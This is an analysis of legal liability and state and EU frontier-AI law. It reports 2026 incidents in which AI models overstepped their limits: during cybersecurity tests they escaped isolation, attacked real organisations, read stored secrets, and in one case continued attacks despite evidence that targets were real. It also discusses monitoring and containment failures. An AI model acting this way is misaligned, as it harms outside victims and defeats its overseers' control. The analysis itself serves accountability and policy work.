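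A company usually isn't liable for harm caused by an independent contractor. If Larch hires an electrical firm and that firm's electrician cuts the cable, the neighbour normally has to claim against the firm. To tell contractors from employees, courts look at who can direct the work, who supplies the equipment and whether the worker runs a separate business. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays was not vicariously liable for assaults allegedly committed by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account.

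Larch can still be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it hired a firm with a bad safety record or gave it the wrong plans. Some duties are also non-delegable, so a company can hire a contractor to do the work but is still liable if the contractor does it carelessly. In 2013 the same court held that an English education authority could owe such a duty to a pupil who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by contractors. Some unusually dangerous work also carries a non-delegable duty. Testing how well a model can attack computers with its safeguards switched off arguably counts as such work, although a developer doesn't have the kind of relationship with strangers on the internet that a school has with its pupils.

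### Employee, tool or tiger

In law, an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf, so an AI agent is not one. Nobody can sue it, and it has no assets to pay damages. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that a person committed, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

A court could treat the agent as a tool and ask whether the people who made or used it were careless. This approach works when an agent gives a customer bad information. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, and made the airline pay. But an agent that chooses its own targets is unlike a tool, and in the incidents of 2026 agents attacked organisations that no employee had selected.

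The common law already has rules for animals, which act on their own and can't be sued. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however securely they caged it. A similar rule for AI agents would be simple for victims, but it would leave open who counts as the keeper when one company makes the model and another provides the safeguards that contain it.

The comparison with an employee is more helpful for deciding which acts belong to a company. An agent that attacks a real company instead of a fictional one is still doing its company's work, much as a demolition crew that knocks down the wrong house is still doing its employer's. The comparison fails when an agent goes well beyond its task. An employee who does that can be sued for the damage even if her employer is not liable, but an AI agent cannot. If a company could disown everything its AI agents did without authorisation,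 nobody might be held responsible for the acts that cause most concern. An assessor should therefore start by attributing to a company everything done by the agents it runs, authorised or not, and then ask who else could have prevented it.

### Who ran Anthropic's tests

Irregular is a security firm that tests AI models for several competing developers. In the exercises discussed here, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open.

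The best reading is that Anthropic ran these tests in environments that Irregular had built and helped to operate. In a later assessment, Anthropic places all the incidents within "cybersecurity evaluations we regularly run before release" and says that its partner built them. Anthropic also wrote the instructions and chose to run the models without their usual safeguards. News reports often describe the tests as Irregular's, and Irregular does say that it routinely runs evaluations, but calling it the sole operator would wrongly suggest that Anthropic only supplied a model and waited for the results.

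Either company could have stopped the incidents. Anthropic says that both could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed since April, and a fourth, which it found in August, dated from January. The two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

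Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained in September that the company's first reply had not addressed the question. The answer matters more than the wording of the contract, because the logs go unreviewed if each company thinks the other is reviewing them.

In July, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was making a promise about the fixes and did not concede that it must compensate anyone.

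In the later assessment, Anthropic instead found that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its own record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, but the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

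This moves some of the responsibility towards Anthropic, because Irregular did not train Claude. Irregular remains responsible too, since Anthropic still believes that sealed environments would have prevented all of the incidents. Better-behaved models might also have prevented them. Each failure was probably necessary for the harm, so it would be a mistake to reduce one company's responsibility simply because the other's has grown.

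### The same tester at Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta's model Muse Spark entered another company's systems and, according to The Information, changed them. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses". The word "independent" describes Irregular as a contractor, whether or not Meta meant it in the legal sense. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

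OpenAI gave a similar explanation for a case of its own. It says Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says Irregular "was running" the tests, a clearer division of roles than in Anthropic's case.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed this on 18 September and said it had made sure the companies knew and had worked with its testing partner to change the procedures. Google did not consider the behaviour misaligned, because Gemini stopped after identifying the systems as real. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* adds that Google had known about the incident since the end of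 July and, for the same reason, thought no public disclosure was required.

Anthropic's experiments are a reason to doubt that argument. One of its models also stopped after identifying its target as real, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs. Google may have better evidence about Gemini than it has published. Without that evidence, three runs that ended well are a weak guide to what the model would usually do. The companies whose systems Gemini entered also had an interest in knowing about the intrusions, regardless of why it stopped.

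In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts some of the blame. It attributes the clash of names to "human oversight" and says internet access was unintentionally available. It also points out that the models targeted the real site "despite receiving no such instructions". The firm plans to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with customers more clearly. Irregular says it often has only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which may explain some mistakes. But the customers who want results that quickly share responsibility for the schedule.

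Irregular argues that the disclosures concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, replies that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. Treating them as one incident is reasonable for repairs, because one correction may protect every customer, but each victim has a separate loss to be compensated.

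### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them and entered Hugging Face's systems. This happened during security tests that OpenAI ran itself, without an outside tester. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model operating with reduced safeguards, and describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* confirms that Irregular was not involved.

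OpenAI might have prevented the attack even without knowing about the software flaw, previously unknown to anyone, that caused the isolation to fail. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's own report that an internal team noticed the models communicating without permission in late May and that nobody escalated the matter. OpenAI could have stopped the tests then.

The agents also harmed OpenAI. They entered its internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows that a company doesn't necessarily control an agent that runs on its chips. But being a victim doesn't excuse the company from answering to outsiders, just as it doesn't excuse an employer whose employee steals from it.

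| Developer and model | Who ran the test | Who could have stopped it | Explanation given | What the developer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular | Both | A misunderstanding with Irregular; later, the models' behaviour as well | Fixing the problems as if it alone were responsible |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Irregular | Irregular, and Meta if it had checked the set-up | Irregular's misconfiguration | Investigating and publishing an account |
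| Google, Gemini | Irregular | Irregular, and Google if it had checked the set-up | Gemini mistook real sites for part of the test | Making sure the companies knew and changing procedures |
| OpenAI, models that attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | The models' misaligned actions | Strengthening its security and the models' alignment |

Later cases were less serious but show how hard it can be to trace an agent to a company. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* relays an October Bloomberg report that a Claude model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder, leaving the name and contact fields empty, and that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of American agencies, including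 the Census Bureau. In another case, the research laboratory Transluce could say only that the agents behind a failed attack on the Education Department's website were presumably linked to OpenAI. Rules about who must pay do little for a victim who can't identify the company, and the developer's own records may be the only way to establish whose agent it was. The US administration has since told AI companies to remedy such incidents and notify those affected.

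### Whether the developer should answer for everything

The main argument for holding the developer responsible is that it trained the model, decided to test it without the usual safeguards and chose the testing partner. It also normally knows the most about how the model behaves and gains the most from a successful release. A small company whose database has been copied can't be expected to work out from outside whether Anthropic's instructions or Irregular's network caused the intrusion. If the developer must pay in either case, the victim needs to identify only one company, and the developer has a reason to inspect its contractors.

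The objection is that a tester that never pays for the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. One mistake at Irregular affected the models of four developers, and a single check there might have protected the targets of all four. Irregular risks losing customers over its mistakes, but it can also keep mistakes quiet. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that in August the company declined to say whether any developers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google's cases became public six weeks later.

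Splitting the cost can give both companies a reason to take care, but only if the split is right. Suppose Larch's tester can check its network connections for $50,000 a year, which would prevent $200,000 of expected harm to outsiders. Larch can monitor the runs live for $100,000 a year, which would prevent a further $150,000. Both precautions are worth their cost.

| Larch's share of the harm | Tester's saving from checking | Larch's saving from monitoring | Precautions taken |
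|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $150,000 | Monitoring only |
| 70% | $60,000 | $105,000 | Both |
| 50% | $100,000 | $75,000 | Checking only |

An equal split would give Larch too little reason to monitor. Both companies take precautions only if the tester's share is between a quarter and a third. No court would know these figures precisely, but it could ask whether each company took reasonable precautions. If Larch had monitored the runs and the tester had skipped its check, the tester would have to pay for all the harm the check would have prevented. That would give the tester a clear reason to spend $50,000 on the check.

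That approach needs a standard of reasonable care, which the industry had barely begun to write. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should block internet access by default, verify the block before each evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor it throughout. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. It also admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which makes it harder to blame Irregular alone for the failure.

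The victim's claim can be separate from the dispute between the companies. Many legal systems apply joint and several liability when two parties cause the same harm. The victim can then recover the full amount from either company, and whichever one pays can recover a share from the other. Larch could promise to compensate outsiders immediately and write the tester's 30% share into their contract. The tester would still have a reason to take care, as long as it had enough money or insurance to pay that share.

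Independent testing is a harder case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took unauthorised actions against real software developers. The institute says its investigation found no harm. Anthropic had trained the model, but the institute had decided to give it internet access. If Anthropic had to pay for any damage caused in such tests, it would want a say in how the institute ran them, which would make the institute's findings less independent.

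## How laws decide which company is covered

A law that requires safety plans and incident reports has to identify the company it covers before anything goes wrong, whereas a court can take years after an accident to work out which company should pay. American state laws on advanced AI identify the company in two steps. They first establish whose model it is, which depends mainly on who trained it, and then how large that company is, which determines how many duties it has. The European Union's AI Act has its own version of the first step but no test of company size.

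### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, often for particular tasks), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

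A frontier developer is a person, including a company, that has trained such a model or begun to train one, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A company can therefore come under the law before its training run reaches the threshold.

Some arithmetic shows who can afford this. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

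At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million. A company with little revenue can pay this only if it has rich investors or a rich parent.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries.

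SB 53 applies something close to the use rule to training, since chip ownership doesn't matter, and the control rule to revenue. Suppose Larch earns $300 million a year. If a parent company with $250 million of revenue controls Larch, the total is $550 million and Larch counts as large, even if the parent owns only 51% of it. Northgate's revenue would not be added, even if it were billions, because its 15% stake carries no votes.

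SB 53 does not define control, so it is unclear whether an owner controls a company in cases where accounting and export rules disagree, such as when a 49% owner runs the company through its board.

Using the previous year's revenue also delays a developer's classification as large. A developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 does not qualify until January 2028. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew fivefold in five months in 2026, so a developer could become important well before it is legally classified as large.

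### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follow California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

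The amendments to New York's RAISE Act changed how the law measures a developer's size. An early State Senate print defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version uses revenue instead of computing spending, so fewer developers have the additional duties. The revenue threshold, the training threshold and the definition of an affiliate now match California's.

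The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bases a developer's duties and penalties partly on its size. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from using their models internally, and file a statement that identifies their main owners. The penalties for breaking the reporting and safety rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

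Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, with affiliates included.

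Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Developers can therefore write one set of documents, but a company outside the shared definitions may escape all three laws.

One important difference between the definitions is that a "person" in New York and Illinois can be a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", while California's list of definitions has no entry for "person".

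### The European Union's "provider"

The AI Act gives the main duties to the provider of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, for example by download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

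A provider's duties under EU law depend on the model. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A start-up with no revenue has the same duties for such a model as Google does. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so any model that reaches it is well inside the EU's strictest category.

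The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the main cases:

- If Alder develops a model for Sorrel and Sorrel puts it on the market, Sorrel is the provider.
- If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually their coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts.
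- If Sorrel uploads its model to another company's platform, Sorrel is still the provider.
- If Sorrel releases a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for the EU market, Sorrel is normally the provider. If Sorrel had explicitly ruled out use in the EU, the other company is.

In the last case, the duty applies once the model is brought into Europe. Without this rule, a developer could say its model is not for use in Europe, let resellers bring it in anyway, and leave nobody responsible for it.

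The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies start with a finished model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It then has to document only its changes. But if the original poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third figure is an "indicative criterion" and never applies to the original developer, whose later versions of a model count as the same model.

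SB 53 counts operations differently. The table shows what happens when Sorrel modifies a model that Larch trained. Computing power is in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Larch's original training | Sorrel's modification | Ratio | Is Sorrel an EU provider? | Is Sorrel a frontier developer under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 37.5% | Yes | Probably not |
| 6 | 1.5 | 25% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 2.5 | 42% | Yes | Yes |

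In the first row, the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. Read literally, SB 53 then applies to a model with no frontier developer.

A court could close this gap by counting Larch's original training as Sorrel's, since under SB 53 a modified model's compute includes the original training run. But then anyone who fine-tuned a freely available model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, even for an afternoon, would become a frontier developer. The literal reading is more sensible, although it leaves some models uncovered.

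The second row shows a weakness in the EU's ratio. Sorrel has used enough computing power to train a frontier model from scratch, yet it escapes the provider's duties because Larch used more. The larger the original model, the more training a modifier can add without becoming responsible for the result. Successive modifications can also escape the ratio. If three companies in turn each added 30%, each would stay below a third, but the final model would contain almost as much new training as old, and it isn't clear that any of the three would be a provider.

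Modifiers often don't know how much computing power training the original model took. Fallback thresholds then apply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The ordinary threshold for Larch's larger model would be 2 × 10²⁶, 60 times higher. Larch could therefore affect Sorrel's legal position by keeping its training figures secret.

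### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI almost certainly counts as a frontier developer. Under the same assumption about chip speed, Colossus 1 alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in under eleven days. Its size is not in doubt either. SpaceX controls xAI, so SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites counts, and SpaceX took in about $14.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That includes the rent from Anthropic, which therefore helps to make its rival large in law.

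SpaceX's takeover of xAI probably didn't change whether the two companies were affiliates. If Elon Musk already controlled both, they were under common control and therefore affiliates before the merger. The affiliate test is better than a record of takeovers at identifying groups controlled by a person instead of a parent company.

It is harder to tell whether a company counts as large after an unrelated company buys it. Suppose Alder earned $200 million in 2026, Sorrel earned $400 million, and Sorrel buys Alder in 2027. The natural reading is that Alder's total includes last year's revenue from all its present affiliates, which gives $600 million and makes Alder large immediately. But the laws could also be read as counting only companies that were affiliates when they earned the money, in which case Alder would not be large until 2028. A regulator could settle this with a one-sentence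 rule, and New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make such rules.

Affiliation affects only whether a developer counts as large. SpaceX's revenue makes xAI a large developer, but it does not make SpaceX a frontier developer or require SpaceX to write a safety framework. If SpaceX trains the models itself, as it may once it has absorbed xAI, it becomes the developer, and the framework has to cover its frontier models wherever in the company they run.

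### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring, and British regulators found that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but did not control it. If an American court took the same view of control, Microsoft would not be OpenAI's affiliate. The OpenAI Foundation probably would be, because it appoints OpenAI's board.

This doesn't affect OpenAI, whose own revenue is far above $500 million, but it could decide whether a smaller developer counts as large. If Larch earned $300 million and Northgate held 27% of its votes, Larch would count as large only if a court found that Northgate controlled it. Larch's lawyers would then have a reason to keep Northgate's rights just short of control, and Larch could still receive all the money and chips it needed.

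Microsoft doesn't become the developer of OpenAI's models by running them for its own customers. Under the American laws, the developer is whoever trained the model, and under the European guidelines, OpenAI remains the provider if it released the model first. Microsoft has duties as a frontier developer only for models it trains itself.

Minority shareholders do appear in the statements that large developers must file. In New York, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. While OpenAI is private, its list should include Microsoft. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold rises to 50%. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, Amazon's 14.7% and Google's 13.7% have been too small for the list, although the share sale itself did not reduce the two companies' influence. Legislators may have assumed that investors in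 public companies disclose large holdings anyway.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber sent to the other, has the same ownership lists and adds a stricter rule for auditors. A large developer cannot hire an auditor if either has any financial interest in the other. This version therefore uses a different test of the company's boundary for each purpose: use for training, control for revenue, percentage owned for the list of owners, and any financial interest for auditors. These choices make sense together, because an auditor that owns 2% of a developer can't direct a training run but may still hesitate to publish a damning audit.

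### Buying a finished model

Suppose Larch trains a model and sells it to Hazel, a fictional company that has never trained one. Under the early New York print, Hazel would become the responsible developer if Larch transferred full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none.

The amendments removed that clause when they repealed the whole original article. Under the replacement, buying a model does not make anyone a developer. The new article requires only that a large developer renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes. Illinois has a similar renewal rule.

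Hazel trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer in any of the three states, while Larch still is because it trained the model. But New York requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and Larch could argue that the model is no longer its own. If that argument succeeded, New York might not hear of an accident from either company.

One clause in New York's Act could help, because it provides for penalties against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required disclosure statement. But the Act does not define a large frontier model, and only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so Hazel would have a good defence.

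If Hazel instead buys Larch itself, Larch remains the same legal person and is still the frontier developer, so it keeps its duties. Hazel's revenue now counts towards Larch's size. A sale of the model alone may leave the duties with a seller that can no longer carry them out. For example, Larch could sell its only model, pay the proceeds to its shareholders and close.

This gap matters less when the buyer also trains frontier models, because the purchased model would then probably count as one of "its" models. Most companies that could afford to buy such a model do train their own. The more likely exceptions are a cloud company, a defence contractor or an investment fund that wants a powerful model for its own use.

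If Larch has already released the model in the EU, Larch is the provider there, and Hazel becomes one only if it modifies the model heavily. If Larch hasn't released it there and Hazel puts it on the EU market under its own name, Hazel looks like the provider. This is open to some dispute, because the law's phrase "has a model developed" describes ordering a new model more naturally than buying an existing one.

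### A joint venture between equals

Northgate and Sorrel train a model together. Each contributes 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total, but neither company reaches the threshold alone.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, the two companies are a group acting in concert. The group counts as a person, and that person has trained a frontier model. California would have to persuade a court either to treat the companies as one person on some other ground, or to treat one company as having begun the whole training run and used all the computing power.

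Now suppose Northgate and Sorrel set up a new company, Rowan, own half each and have it train the model. Rowan is clearly the frontier developer, but it has no revenue yet, so whether it is large depends on whether its owners' revenue counts. Under the accountants' definition, neither owner controls Rowan if each can block the other. Rowan would then have no affiliates and would not be large, although two rich companies own all of it. If Northgate held 51% and Sorrel 49%, Northgate would normally control Rowan, and all of Northgate's revenue would count. Moving 1% of the shares from Northgate to Sorrel could therefore remove most of Rowan's duties without affecting what it can build.

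A court could avoid this by finding that Northgate and Sorrel control Rowan jointly and that joint control is enough. The definition in the three laws doesn't rule that out. New York and Illinois could also treat the owners, acting in concert through Rowan, as the developer. A clearer law would include every company that shares control, as the financial-control approach in carbon accounting does.

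The EU needs to identify one provider among the partners, but it doesn't need to measure their revenue. The coordinator is a reasonable choice if it holds the documents and can order changes. If the partners named a small office with no access to the model as coordinator, the Commission would have to disregard that title. The guidelines allow this because they make the answer depend on the facts.

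### The case for regulating companies instead of models

All these laws start with a model and then identify the company behind it. In a 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan instead suggest covering a developer based on characteristics of the company itself, such as how much it spends on AI research. The law would then deal with all of the developer's risky activities.

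One reason is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, though it beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. They also expect a fixed threshold to cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier as computing gets cheaper.

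Counting the operations is difficult too. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run or abandon an experiment, and a law has to specify whether each counts. Under the European guidelines, computing used to generate training data counts, even if the developer discards some of the data, but failed experiments don't. The guidelines also require estimates to be accurate to within 30%. These rules are workable, but another jurisdiction could choose different ones, and a model could then be covered by one law but not by another with the same threshold.

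Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a hostile state steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent both. Many small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none reaches a threshold.

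The state laws already deal with part of this, because a model triggers them but many of their duties concern the company. New York's framework must cover risks from internal use, the company's own governance, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from insiders as well as outsiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan say such hybrids could be a sensible intermediate step.

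These laws still have gaps. New York's list requires security for weights but does not mention algorithms. A thief who took the method for training a model but not its weights could do as much damage. The laws also only partly cover combinations of models. If a frontier agent obtained dangerous biological knowledge from a smaller model and helped someone make a weapon, the law would treat that as a catastrophic risk because the frontier model contributed to it. If 200 small models did the same thing together, there might be no frontier model for the law to apply to.

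A company-based law would also make it less important to decide when a changed model counts as new. New York requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model and lets large developers describe in their frameworks how they decide which models qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any new dangerous capabilities in everything they train, store or release, and report major decisions as they make them. New York's summaries of internal risk already work in much the same way, since they are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule.

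They reject a third approach, regulating how people use AI, partly because users can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Such rules can also apply very broadly. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small firm that advertised a job on social media to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advert.

### One billion dollars of research

One sample law would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the revenue test's delay.

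The sample wording does not say how to count spending across a corporate group. If a parent spends $600 million and its subsidiary another $600 million, each entity is below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan clearly don't want that result, since their conclusion refers to "related entities acting in concert" and they expect courts to see through sham divisions. But courts should not have to do that, because adding "together with its affiliates", as the state laws do for revenue, would give a total of $1.2 billion without anyone having to prove bad faith.

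Spending is in principle a better measure than group revenue, which is a poor guide to how much AI work a company does. Under the state laws, a supermarket group with $40 billion in revenue that spent $150 million training one model just above the threshold would be a large frontier developer, but a laboratory that spends $3 billion of its investors' money a year and sells nothing would not. The laboratory would have lighter duties even though it is much closer to the project that worries Kokotajlo, which keeps its discoveries to itself to build up a lead.

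Revenue has practical advantages. Auditors check it, investors punish companies for understating it, and a company that has it can usually afford to comply. AI research spending has no equally settled definition, which leaves much more room for judgement. For example, outside estimates of DeepMind's portion of Google's shared chips vary widely.

Owning chips instead of renting them could also distort a spending test. Suppose Larch rents chips for research at $1.1 billion a year, which puts it over the threshold. Northgate's own laboratory uses the same number of chips, bought two years ago for $3 billion. Its spending on chips this year is zero if the law counts cash, or $600 million if the law spreads the purchase over five years. Only Larch is certain to be covered, even though both laboratories can do the same research. A law could correct this by counting the market rent of the chips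 a company owns and uses as part of its spending.

A law could also combine the measures and treat a frontier developer as large if it passed either the revenue test or the spending test. That would cover the secretive laboratory, but it would still cover the supermarket. If a developer had to pass both tests, neither company would be covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about another objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. If fifty firms could each train a model that helps people make biological weapons for $20 million, a threshold of $1 billion would miss all of them. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else, and suggest that society would have to invest heavily in defences. The objection is fair, but it applies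 equally to the state laws, which would leave out any of those models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Ways to fall outside a rule

A company can try to escape these laws by rearranging itself, and the drafting stops some attempts better than others.

| Attempt | Drafting that answers it | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting revenue among sister companies | Adding the revenue of all affiliates | Owners with equal stakes and no single controller |
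| Splitting training among sister companies | Treating a group acting in concert as one person (New York and Illinois) | The same split under California's law |
| Paying a contractor to train the model | Covering whoever "initiated the training" or has a model developed | A vague order that leaves the contractor to decide what to train |
| Selling the finished model | Moving the duties to the buyer, as New York's early print did | In all three states, a buyer that trains nothing |
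| Releasing the model only outside the EU | Making the company that brings it into the EU the provider | Use that never reaches the EU market |

Splitting the training between subsidiaries is the least obvious of these. SB 53 includes affiliates when it measures revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing power that "the person" has used. Suppose one Larch subsidiary uses 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations for the first stage of training, then passes the model to a sister company, which adds 0.6 × 10²⁶. The group has built a frontier model, but each subsidiary can say it stayed below the 10²⁶ threshold. California could reply that their parent company began the training and directed both stages. It would be simpler for the law to combine affiliates' computing power as it does their revenue.

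Contracting out the training is harder to exploit. If Sorrel orders a model and Alder trains it, Alder is a frontier developer because it did the training, and Sorrel may be one too because it initiated the training. The European approach gives the duties to Sorrel alone once it releases the model. Covering both companies is safer if Alder keeps a copy, while covering only one makes it clearer who must file the report. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. That wouldn't necessarily protect a company that paid a university to train its model, because the exemption belongs to the university.

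The New York law also preserves a large developer's right to argue after an incident that someone else, such as a contractor, was responsible for the harm. But the developer must still report the incident, and it can't wait until that argument is settled. In Illinois, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors carry them out. If a similar rule had applied to the security tests of 2026, an auditor might have discovered that nobody was reviewing the network logs.

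A company could also use knowledge distillation, which means using a large, dangerous model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. An early print of the New York bill defined this technique, but the final version does not. A distilled model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is therefore not a frontier model in its own right, whatever it can do. If the developer also has a frontier model, its framework has to cover that model but not necessarily the distilled one.

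Companies seem unlikely to restructure often to avoid these laws. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and failing to file a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day. Splitting a laboratory in two would slow its research and probably cost far more than these penalties. The gaps in the laws are more likely to matter when companies fall into them for ordinary commercial reasons, by sharing a venture equally, buying a model instead of the company that made it, or training someone else's model a little further.
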